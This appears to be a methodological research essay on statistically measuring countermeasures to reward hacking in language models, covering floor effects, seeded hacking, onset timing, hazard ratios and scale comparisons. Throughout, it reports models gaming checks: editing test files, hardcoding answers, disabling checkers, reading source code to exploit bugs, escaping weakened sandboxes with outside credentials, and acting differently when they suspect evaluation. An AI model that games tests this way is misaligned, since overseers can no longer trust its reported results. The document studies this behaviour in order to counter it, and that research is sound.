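When the baseline hack rate is near 100%, the number of attempts needed to detect a countermeasure's effect depends on whether it halves the rate or the odds of hacking. Halving a 98% rate is easy to detect, but halving the odds lowers it only to 96%, which takes about 1,200 attempts per condition to detect. Halving the odds from a 50% baseline takes about 130 attempts per condition to detect (computed).

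### A pooled result with little to say about half the models

In Thaman's hardened environment, the average hack rate across 13 models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, but six of those models had baselines under 1% on the standard tasks: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. If all models count equally, these six account for only 5% of the hacking in his results for individual models. The average would still have reached 0.8% if hardening had no effect on these six and the other seven dropped to about 1.1%, or if hardening doubled hacking in all six and the other seven dropped to about 0.7% (computed).

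Thaman reports the hardened rate only for all models together, but separate results would not have helped much here. With about 275 observations, a rate below 1% means at most two hacks, fewer than the minimum of six. The narrow confidence interval for the pooled reduction, 4.8 to 6.6 points, applies to this mix of models as a whole, not to each model.

The pooled baseline of 6.5% is also higher than it should be, since the 13 individual rates average 4.6% (computed). Thaman doesn't explain the gap. The pooled figure may include his harder task variants, where the average is 9.2%, and a mixture with about 42% hard tasks would give 6.5%. However, harder tasks should also have lowered task success, and the pooled success rate of 83.2% is almost identical to the average for the individual models, 83.1% (computed). Including more of the long chains should have lowered success too, because a chain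 succeeds only if every step does, so the cause remains unclear. With a baseline of 4.6%, the relative reduction would be 82% instead of 87.7%, and hardening would still look very effective for the models that hack.

The tests of each part of the hardening show another floor effect. Restricting file access alone removed 2.4 points, randomizing intermediate outputs 1.3, protecting the grader 2.7 and verifying each step 2.1. These add up to 8.5 points, more than the 6.5 there were to remove. If each measure removed the same proportion of the hacking left by the others as it did alone, the combination would leave 1.3% (computed). The actual 0.8% is somewhat lower, which fits Thaman's conclusion that the measures block different exploits. Adding percentage points would wrongly suggest that the measures interfered with each other.

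### Low baselines in current frontier models

Some of the newest models have failure rates near 0% on tests that earlier models often failed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of a behaviour closely related to reward hacking. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

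An instruction to stay inside the sandbox could therefore lower the rate by at most 39 percentage points in Mythos 5 and 3.1 in Mythos 5.2. The test has enough attempts to detect a halving of the rate in Mythos 5.2, which takes about 1,500 per condition, but detecting a one-quarter reduction would take about 6,900 (computed). The low rate may not carry over to ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

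Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models independently, found an even wider spread of hack rates on a single set of 25 scenarios. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked 0.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Grok 4.7 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Detecting a halving of the hack rate would take about 36 attempts per condition for Gemini and 5,800 for Astra (computed). One hack in 25 attempts would be 4%, so Astra's 0.8% must come from repeated runs. If it was one hack in 125 attempts, the exact confidence interval would extend to 4.4% and include Opus 5.5's rate.

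For rates with and without an instruction not to hack, there is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April. These are the figures as given in *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, with the relative changes computed:

| Impossible tasks | Model | No instruction | Told not to hack | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | −47% |
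| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | −17% |
| Computer use | Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% | −71% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% | +32% |

Mythos Preview had the lower baseline in both tests, yet its hack rate fell by more percentage points. A floor effect would have made its drop smaller, so it can't explain why the instruction seemed to work better on this newer model. The difference might be due to chance. All four coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts each. If that was the sample size, Mythos Preview's hacks fell from 15 in 40 to 8 in 40, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.14 for that drop (computed).

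### Making honest work harder

When more attempts are too expensive, a researcher can change the test so that untreated models hack more. One way is to make the honest solution harder without touching the exploit. Thaman's hard variants have two to ten times as much data, more decoys and tighter limits on time and memory. The median number of tool calls in a successful honest solution rose from 12 to 23. The table shows what this did to three models' baselines and to the number of attempts needed to detect a halving (attempts computed):

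| Model | Standard tasks | Attempts per condition | Hard tasks | Attempts per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | no estimate possible | 1.8% | 2,600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 7,800 | 3.9% | 1,200 |
| o3 | 11.8% | 360 | 19.6% | 200 |

The gain is largest for the models that most need it, although Sonnet 4.5 is still expensive to test.

Roth and colleagues varied difficulty in finer steps. They lowered the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Hack rates rose steadily with difficulty in most models and games. In one Wordle game with two guesses, a model read the source code and found that the program filled in guesses shorter than five letters with letters from the secret word. The model decided to exploit this, then also looked for a file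 with the answer.

Harder tasks test how well a countermeasure works when honest effort often fails, rather than in ordinary use. The results may differ, since a warning may be enough when the honest solution takes a few minutes but not when it's nearly impossible. Difficulty also depends on the model, since a task that takes a large model some effort may be impossible for a small one. Researchers can give both models the same tasks, which keeps the exploits comparable, or choose tasks that each model solves honestly about equally often, which keeps the temptation to hack comparable. They usually can't do both.

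### A ladder of exploits

The alternative is to make the exploit easier. Roth and colleagues gave each model a simulated file system along with its game and hid the solution somewhere in it. A program flags any attempt to open the solution file, so no judge has to interpret the model's behaviour. For Wordle, they built six levels:

- Level 0: the file is in the model's home folder, and the prompt gives its location.
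- Level 1: the file is in the home folder among decoys, and the model has to list the contents to find it.
- Levels 2 and 3: the file is one or two folders down.
- Level 4: there are many more decoy files and folders.
- Level 5: the file is also encrypted, and the key is in another folder.

Five models were run 30 times at each level. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file every time at level 0 and never at any other level. In the other three models, the hack rate fell more gradually as the exploit got harder.

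No level of this ladder is suitable for testing a countermeasure on Qwen or Kimi, because their hack rates are at the ceiling at level 0 and at the floor from level 1 on. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since 30 out of 30 implies a rate of at least 88% and zero out of 30 a rate of at most 12% (computed). But the first step changes two things. The model no longer has to search, and it gets a prompt that mentions the solution file, which it could reasonably take as permission to open it. Roth and colleagues point out that a model may open a file out of curiosity. An intermediate level might show the model a list of the files in its home folder without drawing attention to any of them, which would remove the search without hinting at permission.

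The zeros also apply only to this exploit in this game. When Roth and colleagues hid solutions at level 2 in eleven different games, Qwen opened them in 12% of its three-game series and Kimi in 1.8%. When they planted bugs in the rules of five games instead, Qwen exploited them in 50% and Kimi in 40%. A researcher whose model has a hack rate near 0% should try another type of exploit before concluding that the model doesn't hack.

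A ladder works best when every model runs on every level, with and without the countermeasure. The researcher can then compare the models at levels where all of them hack between, say, 10% and 90% of the time. Giving each model whichever level puts it near 50% would use fewer attempts, but differences between the models could then come from differences between the exploits. Dropping the models whose hack rates are always near 0% or 100%, as Roth and colleagues did in their graph of the ladder, also creates a selection problem.

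The effect of a countermeasure may also vary along the ladder. In an experiment separate from the ladder, Roth and colleagues found that an explicit ban on hacking lowered the hack rate in all five of their models but did not eliminate hacking. A ban might work much better at level 0, where it directly contradicts the hint, than at level 3, where a model that has searched through folders is already close to hacking.

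### Seeding hacks by fine-tuning

A researcher can also teach a model the exploit before reinforcement learning starts, as Khalifa and colleagues did in Countdown-Code with solutions from o4-mini. Of the 15,599 examples, 1.2% used the exploit, which is fewer than 200 (computed). The eight models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack without these examples.

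After fine-tuning on the o4-mini solutions, the remaining models still almost never hacked. Although they had all seen the same small number of cheating examples, reinforcement learning raised the hack rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B above 96%, while Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% and Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero.

However, researchers could give two models similar mid-range baselines by adjusting the share of examples that cheat. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied this share. With 5%, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hack rate of about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both reached 45% to 52%. Llama-3.2-3B was harder to control, since the share changed how soon it began to hack but not its final rate.

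Seeding does not always raise the baseline. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60% of the time without any seeding, more than the seeded Qwen2.5-3B did at any of the three doses. The honest examples in the seeding data may have reduced hacking by teaching the seeded model to solve more puzzles.

Khalifa and colleagues tested their countermeasures on the seeded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An honest solution earned a reward of 1, a failure earned 0, and a hack earned 1 minus a penalty of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the share of puzzles solved honestly kept rising. Two prompts that forbade tampering with the checker lowered hacking faster but damaged the model, whose honest solve rate settled near 40% with the milder prompt and fell to zero with the stricter one. Under the stricter prompt, with no honest solutions and a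 hack rate below 20%, more than 80% of answers must have failed (computed). Reports of hack rates near 0% should therefore always include the honest solve rate, because a model that stops producing working answers also stops hacking.

### Does seeded hacking predict discovered hacking?

Seeding is useful for comparing countermeasures only if they affect taught hacks in roughly the same way as hacks a model discovers itself. Seeded models learn more than one hack, which is the best evidence that this might be true. The cheating examples and the later reinforcement learning involved tampering with the puzzle's files. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the same models cheated by writing the expected answers to the visible tests into their code. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to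 38% after it. The penalties in the puzzle environment also lowered this rate, so they affected an exploit that the model had not practised there.

In the puzzle environment, Khalifa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught a specific way of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat, because the seeded 7B model disabled the checker while the unseeded 3B model changed the target number. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison doesn't prove their conclusion. If they are right, any countermeasure aimed at particular exploits, such as a read-only checker or a monitor trained on known hacks, will look more effective on seeded models than on models that find their own exploits.

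The measured effect of a penalty could be biased in the opposite direction. An unseeded model has to find the exploit by chance, and a penalty that catches the first few successes may stop the behaviour from becoming established. A seeded model already knows the exploit when reinforcement learning begins, so the penalty has to suppress an existing behaviour. An effect measured on seeded hacking may therefore understate how well the penalty would prevent discovered hacking. Filtering cheating examples out of the fine-tuning data is the extreme case in the other direction, because it prevents seeding but has no effect on exploits that a model finds during reinforcement learning.

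Qwen2.5-Coder-7B would suit a direct test because it learns to hack without seeding. A researcher could adjust the seeding dose until seeded and unseeded copies have the same untreated hack rate, then train both with the same penalty and compare the reductions. Until someone runs this test for a given countermeasure, results on seeded models are better evidence of how models respond once they know an exploit than of how many would have learned it.

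## Matching training compute and the time at which hacking starts

The number of runs that learn an exploit on their own depends partly on how long they train. If two models need different amounts of training to find the exploit, a fixed training budget can make the same countermeasure look strong in one and weak in the other.

### A scale trend from a fixed budget

The runs in Wu and Tang and in *Steering RL Training* each sampled 51,200 answers. Suppose a small model produces a working exploit once in 100,000 answers and a larger one once in 10,000. The exploit would then appear at least once in about 40% of the small model's runs and more than 99% of the larger model's, so the share of runs with the exploit would rise steeply with model size. If the small model's runs sampled ten times as many answers, its share would also exceed 99% and the rise would disappear.

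More generally, if each answer has the same small probability λ of containing the exploit and a run samples *C* answers, the share of runs with at least one discovery is

1 − exp(−λ*C*).

The product λ*C* is the expected number of discoveries per run, about 0.5 for the small model and 5 for the large one.

The formula counts a run as hacking from the first hack it discovers. That is reasonable only if finding the first hack takes much longer than the growth in hacking that follows, which was not the case for Qwen3-4B in the test-overwriting environment. The model initially hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of its answers, or about once every four steps, but onset took 80 to 100 steps. If hacking grew at a steady exponential rate from 0.09% to half of all answers, it doubled about every ten steps. Halving the starting rate would then have delayed onset by only one doubling, or about ten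 steps (computed).

Two adjustments make the formula more realistic. If hacking takes a further *G* answers to become frequent after the first discovery, the formula should use *C* − *G* instead of *C*. If only one discovery in five leads to lasting growth in hacking, λ is a fifth as large.

### Delay or prevention

A countermeasure that halves the rate of discovery doubles the average wait, but the model will still discover the exploit if training runs long enough. Epidemiologists call a vaccine leaky if it works like this, lowering everyone's risk at each exposure. An all-or-nothing vaccine protects some people completely and others not at all. Its equivalent for reward hacking would be to close the loophole in half of the environments, with each run trained in its own environment containing one loophole.

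The table shows the share of runs that hack under each kind of countermeasure, with the relative reduction in brackets (computed):

| Expected discoveries, untreated | Untreated runs | Discovery rate halved | Loophole closed for half the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% (49%) | 4.8% (50%) |
| 1 | 63% | 39% (38%) | 32% (50%) |
| 5 | 99% | 92% (8%) | 50% (50%) |

If the three rows were three models of increasing size, the leaky countermeasure would seem to fade with scale, although it halves the discovery rate in all of them. The measure that stays constant is the hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which runs that have not yet hacked start to do so, and the hazard ratio is the treated hazard divided by the untreated one. If this ratio is constant throughout training, it follows from the final shares of untreated runs (*u*) and treated runs (*t*) that hack:

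hazard ratio = ln(1 − *t*) / ln(1 − *u*).

This measure is 0.5 in every row for the leaky countermeasure. For the all-or-nothing countermeasure it is 0.49, 0.38 and 0.14, which would make that countermeasure seem to get stronger with scale, even though its relative reduction is constant.

Closing half of the loopholes in a single large environment is usually leaky, even though each repair is permanent, because every run can still find the remaining loopholes. If all the loopholes were equally easy to find, closing half of them would halve λ.

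Even the order of the training problems can delay hacking. *SimHack* used a simulator to choose four orderings predicted to delay hacking. In real training runs with these orderings, hacking started 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings. The loophole stayed open throughout, so a longer run might still have ended in hacking. A study whose training budget ran out between the two onset times would report that reordering the problems prevented hacking.

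### What to hold equal between models

Researchers can match two models' training in at least five ways. In the invented example below, a countermeasure halves the discovery rate of both a 4B and an 8B model. Without it, the 4B model needs 51,200 answers on average to find the exploit, and the 8B model needs a third as many. The 4B model trains for 200 steps of 256 answers. The 8B model samples 512 answers per step, and it reaches the 4B model's final honest solve rate after 12,800 answers. The table gives the share of runs that hack (computed):

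| Held equal | Answers sampled | Untreated | Treated | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *4B model, for reference* | 51,200 | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| Steps | 102,400 | 99.8% | 95% | 5% |
| Answers | 51,200 | 95% | 78% | 18% |
| Floating-point operations | 25,600 | 78% | 53% | 32% |
| Honest performance | 12,800 | 53% | 31% | 41% |
| Multiple of untreated time to onset | 17,100 | 63% | 39% | 38% |

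Depending on the row, the countermeasure is much weaker in the larger model, slightly stronger or exactly as good. Each row answers a different question:

- Equal steps show what happens when a developer reuses a recipe on a larger model. This is the easiest match to arrange and the hardest to interpret, since a step can contain any number of answers.
- Equal answers give both models the same number of chances to find the exploit, so the untreated rates show which model picks it up more easily.
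- Equal floating-point operations (the arithmetic a computer performs) are relevant to a developer with a fixed budget who is choosing between a small model trained for longer and a large one trained more briefly.
- Equal honest performance shows how much hacking comes with a given level of usefulness. The solve rate should come from runs without the loophole, because hacking can lower it.
- Equal multiples of the untreated time to onset show whether the countermeasure works equally well on two models that have had the same opportunity to start hacking.

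The last match is the best for testing whether a countermeasure's effect changes with scale. It requires untreated runs that hack, and the onset time should come from seeds not used for the baseline, so that chance variation in the baseline runs doesn't also affect when to stop.

If sampling a token takes about two floating-point operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, a run uses roughly 8 × parameters × tokens in total. With the same compute, the 8B model can therefore generate and train on half as many answers as the 4B model if the answers are the same length, and fewer if its answers are longer. GPU time is only loosely related to this estimate. In *SimHack*, a training step took only about 4.6 times as much GPU time for Qwen3-4B as for Qwen3-0.6B (computed), although Qwen3-4B has nearly seven times as many parameters.

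GPU time is also a poor basis for comparing treated and untreated runs of one model. In *Steering RL Training*, a run that stored activations for a probe took about 3.5 hours on five GPUs, compared with 3 hours on four for an untreated run, or 46% more GPU time. At equal GPU time, the treated run would have stopped after about 137 steps instead of 200 (computed from these figures), and the probe would have looked better because training was shorter.

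A researcher who trains well past onset and records hacking, honest solutions and tokens at every step can make most of these comparisons from one set of runs. However, many recipes gradually lower the learning rate towards the planned end of training, so the first 200 steps of a 400-step run have higher learning rates than a complete 200-step run. *SimHack* shows that the learning rate affects when hacking starts.

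### Runs that end before hacking starts

If a run ends without hacking, its onset time is censored, meaning we know only that hacking had not started by the last step. Suppose ten untreated runs start hacking after 20,000 answers on average. With a countermeasure, four of ten runs start hacking after 30,000 answers on average, and the other six reach the end of training at 51,200 answers without hacking. The discovery rate is the number of runs that hacked divided by the total number of answers sampled across all runs before onset or the end of training. That is 10 in 200,000 without the countermeasure and 4 in 427,200 with it, which gives a hazard ratio of 0.19.

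Dropping the six clean runs would leave average onsets of 20,000 and 30,000 answers, which would imply that the countermeasure lowered the rate only to 0.67 of its former value. Setting their onset at 51,200 answers instead would give a ratio of 0.47 (all figures computed). Both methods understate the effect, and the error grows with the number of clean runs.

*SimHack* counts the last step as the onset of a run that never hacks. This does not change the median if most runs hack, but it matters for recipes where few do. For the recipe with the lowest learning rate of the eight tested, both the simulator and a set of real runs predicted the median onset with zero error, presumably because almost no run hacked. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error rises from 11.3% to 12.9% (computed).

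The calculation above assumes a constant discovery rate. If the rate changes during training, a Kaplan–Meier curve shows the share of runs still clean at each point, and Cox regression estimates the hazard ratio without modeling how the rate changes. Both methods include runs that end clean, counting each one up to its last step. They give biased results if a run stopped for a reason connected with hacking, such as a researcher ending it early after seeing suspicious answers.

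Few studies have enough runs to estimate a hazard ratio precisely. In the example, the 95% interval is about 0.06 to 0.60. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halved hazard, a study needs about 65 runs that hack across both conditions (computed). Runs without hacking add very little precision, so a model that rarely hacks needs many more runs in total.

The definition of onset also has to suit both models. *SimHack* uses the first step at which at least half of the answers are hacks. *Steering RL Training* uses the first step at which hacks outnumber correct answers. Under the second definition, a model that solves 10% of its problems reaches onset when its hack rate passes 10%, much earlier than a model that solves 40%, even if hacking grows identically in both. Hacking can also stop after onset. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha,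 Black and Bloom) describes a run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model that learned to hack and then stopped. Requiring the hack rate to stay high for several steps avoids counting a brief spike as onset.

Whether hacking starts earlier can also depend on whether time is counted in training steps or in answers. *SimHack* reports that hacking starts in fewer steps when the model gives more answers to each problem. Going from 16 to 64 answers per problem quadruples the number of answers in each step, so if hacking started in half as many steps, it would still start after twice as many answers (computed).

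### What governs discovery and growth

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies discovery and growth separately. In its environment, CHERRL, a language model scores each answer against a list of criteria. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a planted feature, such as certain words, a tone of blessing, self-praise or a rigid three-part format. The environment records the two scores separately, so it is easy to see when the model starts to pursue the bonus. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four features on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions).

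In two of the eight settings, the model never learned to chase the bonus during training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the feature was too rare there for the model to discover in time. In the other six, onset came between steps 68 and 478. They compared these times with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if good answers have the feature more often than poor ones:

| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds |
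|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |

They conclude that a model discovers a feature sooner if the feature tends to accompany good work, since training then reinforces both. This is plausible, but the evidence is only six runs. They also say that the pattern holds for other bonus sizes, but their figures contradict this. When they repeated the VerInstruct format run and the HealthBench run with certain words using bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the run with the lower odds ratio started hacking earlier at both sizes.

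How fast a hack spreads after the model discovers it seems to depend on how easily the model can produce the feature. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it succeeded 95% to 100% of the time with words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% with the format. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. Larger models can probably handle a demanding format better, so this kind of hack may spread faster in them, but CHERRL has only been used with Qwen3-4B.

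The runs with different bonuses also show how a delay in hacking can be mistaken for prevention. On HealthBench, the share of answers with the rewarded words reached 60% by step 111 with a bonus of 0.5 and by step 168 with a bonus of 0.3. At step 120, the share in the 0.3 run was still below 20%, so the smaller bonus would have seemed to prevent most of the hacking rather than delay it.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tests whether a hack's frequency before training predicts when hacking starts. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote stories about an ancient forest and got a hidden reward for using a particular word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories before training and took 11 steps to reach half of them. "Midnight" started at 1.6% and took 18 steps, while "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when training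 ended at step 100. A study that stopped at step 50 might have concluded that the model would not learn to exploit the reward for "Tuesday".

In Prime Intellect's published numbers, the relationship gets steeper at low frequencies, although Prime Intellect says it flattens below about 1%. Each halving of the starting frequency added about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", and at least 25 steps on average between "midnight" and "Tuesday" (computed). A longer search would explain this, since a word in 0.16% of stories appears in only about one in five batches of 128. However, the lowest frequencies are very uncertain. All the published percentages fit counts out of 640 stories, which would mean one story with "Tuesday", two with "copper" and three with "ocean" (computed).

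A model's initial hack rate is a poor guide to when hacking starts if other things differ. *SimHack* includes a model that had a higher initial hack rate but took longer to reach onset, possibly because the honest task competed with the hack. In another set of Prime Intellect's experiments, the hidden word was "silver" and the model also earned reward for meeting writing constraints. Hacking reached 50% after 38 steps when the model had to meet every constraint to earn the honest reward, which it almost never did. It took 47 steps with a single easy constraint that the model met from the start, and 77 steps with seven constraints that it could gradually get better at meeting. Giving a small and a large model the same tasks therefore does not equalize this competition. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent hacking, especially from their more capable models, after switching to problems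 so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%.

Measuring onset properly is affordable in small experiments of this kind. Prime Intellect puts the cost of a run at $0.64, so 65 runs would cost about $42. *Steering RL Training* puts the cost of a run with a probe at about $60, so 65 of those would cost about $3,900.

Small models can also help predict when larger ones will start hacking. The simulator in *SimHack* learned from ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, then used sample answers from the untrained Qwen3-4B to predict when that model would start hacking under eight recipes. Its median predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for predictions from five real runs of each recipe. The ten small runs used about as much compute as three runs of the larger model. If this works at greater scale, researchers could use it to choose a training budget large enough for an untreated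 model to start hacking.

### Inoculation prompting and faster discovery

Inoculation prompting can make hacking start earlier because it involves asking the model to hack during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it only in supervised fine-tuning, where the training examples already contain the hacks, so the model doesn't have to discover them. They found that the prompts that elicited the unwanted behaviour most strongly before training usually worked best as inoculations, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In reinforcement learning, the same prompts would probably speed up discovery the most, so choosing prompts this way would also tend to make hacking start earlier.

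Matching training compute can make inoculation look harmful in a model that seldom finds the exploit. In a hypothetical example, a model that has learned to hack does so 80% of the time if it was trained without inoculation and 10% of the time if it was trained with it, both measured without the inoculation prompt. Inoculation also causes the model to find the exploit in every training run. If a large model finds it in every run even without inoculation, inoculation lowers the average hack rate from 80% to 10%. If a small model finds it in only a tenth of its runs without inoculation, inoculation raises the average from 8% (a tenth of 80%) to 10%. A longer training budget would change the small model's result, because the model would learn to hack in more of its runs without inoculation.

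Published evidence suggests that inoculation hastens the discovery of hacks, but it is thin. Some researchers oppose using inoculation against reward hacking, partly because hacking began sooner in reinforcement learning experiments they cite and hack rates often stayed high afterwards. In *Steering RL Training*, models hacked during training in every untreated run and all but one of the inoculated runs. When Khalifa and colleagues added an inoculation prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked nearly 100% of the time in training, but both had passed 96% without the prompt, so these rates don't show whether it made them start sooner.

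Prime Intellect measured when hacking started under different prompts. When told that it could optimize for any scoring pattern, the 1B model started hacking at step 51 instead of step 64. A 3B model started at step 66 without this permission, but did not start within 100 steps when given it. Permission seems to have had opposite effects in the two models, but Prime Intellect does not say how many times it repeated each run, and two single runs could easily differ this much by chance. Forbidding the model to write about metals made hacking start earlier in both sizes, at steps 41 and 53, perhaps because the ban made related words such as "silver" more likely.

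Information about an exploit may matter more than permission to use it. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models on invented documents that described several exploits, then put them through reinforcement learning. With the documents alone, Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters learned to hack but GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion did not, so the difference followed model family rather than size. When the prompt also described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack, although the researchers could not get the 120-billion-parameter model to do so consistently.

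An alternative called recontextualization avoids requesting the hack while the model is exploring. The model answers a prompt that requests good behaviour, then is trained on that answer as if the prompt had requested the hack. This should keep discovery of the hack slow, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research points out a possible drawback. If the model finds a hack without being asked for one, training may link the hack less strongly to the prompt, making the inoculation weaker. Recontextualization could then produce fewer runs that hack but a higher hack rate in those that do. A comparison with ordinary inoculation should therefore report the share of runs that hack during training separately from the hack rate of those runs once the prompt is removed, because an average over all runs would combine the two effects.

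According to Anthropic's summary of the fine-tuning experiments, more passes through the training data sometimes weakened inoculation. If a larger model gets fewer passes because each one takes more compute, inoculation may seem to work better on larger models for that reason alone.

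## Testing whether an effect really changes with model scale

Any countermeasure will work somewhat better on one model than another, so a difference between a small model and a large one is weak evidence of a trend with scale. The difference may be due to chance, to how researchers chose the models, or to something about the models other than size.

### Eight models and one countermeasure

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Francesca Gomez tested one countermeasure on eight frontier models from five developers. She used nine programming problems with defective checkers, most of which reject some correct solutions. In each condition, each model tried each problem five times, for a total of 45 episodes per model. An episode counts as a hack if the model hardcodes an answer or edits the test files, even if its solution is correct. The countermeasure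 combines a written policy against reward hacking with a tool for reporting broken tests to a human reviewer.

Across all models, the hack rate fell from 23.6% to 5.3%. The table gives the rates for each model, with exact 95% intervals in brackets (intervals and effects computed from Gomez's counts, treating episodes as independent):

| Model | Baseline | With countermeasure | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
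|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6% (40–70) | 24.4% (13–40) | 31.1 points | 56% | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.5 | 37.8% (24–53) | 0% (0–8) | 37.8 points | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24.4% (13–40) | 17.8% (8–32) | 6.7 points | 27% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22.2% (11–37) | 0% (0–8) | 22.2 points | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.6% (6–29) | 0% (0–8) | 15.6 points | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% (5–27) | 0% (0–8) | 13.3 points | 100% | 0 |
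| Claude Fable 5 | 11.1% (4–24) | 0% (0–8) | 11.1 points | 100% | 0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 8.9% (2–21) | 0% (0–8) | 8.9 points | 100% | 0 |

Grok and Kimi both have a relative reduction of 100%, but the evidence for a large reduction is much stronger for Grok. Grok went from 17 hacks to none, and the exact interval for its odds ratio runs from 0 to 0.17, so its odds of hacking fell at least sixfold. Kimi went from 4 hacks to none, and its interval runs from 0 to about 1.5 (both intervals computed), so its result is compatible with almost no reduction or even a small increase.

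Comparing p-values between models also doesn't show whether an effect differs between them. By Fisher's exact test, the drop is significant for GPT-5.6 Sol (6 hacks to 0, p = 0.03) but not for Claude Fable 5 (5 hacks to 0, p = 0.06; both computed), even though their starting counts differ by only one hack. A paper that reports a significant effect in its large model and none in its small one still needs to test whether the two effects differ.

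These eight models also differ in much more than size. The two Gemini models committed all 19 hacks that remained under the countermeasure, which suggests a difference between model families. Access to different tools could explain part of that difference. The three OpenAI models ran without a text editor and made only 1 of the 95 test-file edits across the four main conditions, while the Gemini models made 85.

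Gomez argues that a reporting channel should keep working as models become more capable, because a more capable agent finds more defects to report. Her regression does not test this claim because it has no measure of capability. The results for individual models also give the claim little support. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the channel most, in 53% of episodes, and still hacked more than any other model. Kimi used it in 4% of episodes and never hacked, but it also never hacked when it had only the written policy.

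### Selecting models by their baseline

Gomez screened models before the main study and kept those with a baseline hack rate of at least 8%, meaning 4 or more hacks in 45 episodes. Six models fell short, three of them by a single hack. She did not screen GPT-5.3 Codex because she already had its results. For all eight models in the main study, the screening and baseline rates match to a tenth of a percentage point, so she almost certainly used the same episodes for both.

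Using the same episodes to screen models and to measure their baseline hack rates makes the countermeasure look better on models near the cutoff, just as choosing problems for their untreated hacks does. A model with a true hack rate of 5% has a 19% chance of producing at least 4 hacks in 45 episodes. When it does, its measured rate averages 10.1%, but it would average 5% again in new episodes, so a countermeasure with no effect would seem to remove half of its hacking (all figures computed). A model like Grok would pass the screening nearly every time, so its measured baseline is almost unbiased.

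The bias is probably small in Gomez's overall result. The three models closest to the cutoff accounted for only 15 of the 85 baseline hacks. If their true rates were half of what she measured, the average baseline would be 21.5% instead of 23.6% (computed). The bias matters more when comparing the countermeasure's effect on Kimi with its effect on Grok.

Researchers can also select on the baseline by testing a countermeasure only where hacking is worst. Khalifa and colleagues tested their countermeasures on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because it was the most susceptible model in their study. The highest of several measured rates is usually partly luck, so rerunning that model without a countermeasure would tend to give a lower rate. The drop in hacking from 96% to below 20% is too large to be luck, but it is little evidence of how the countermeasures would work on a less susceptible model.

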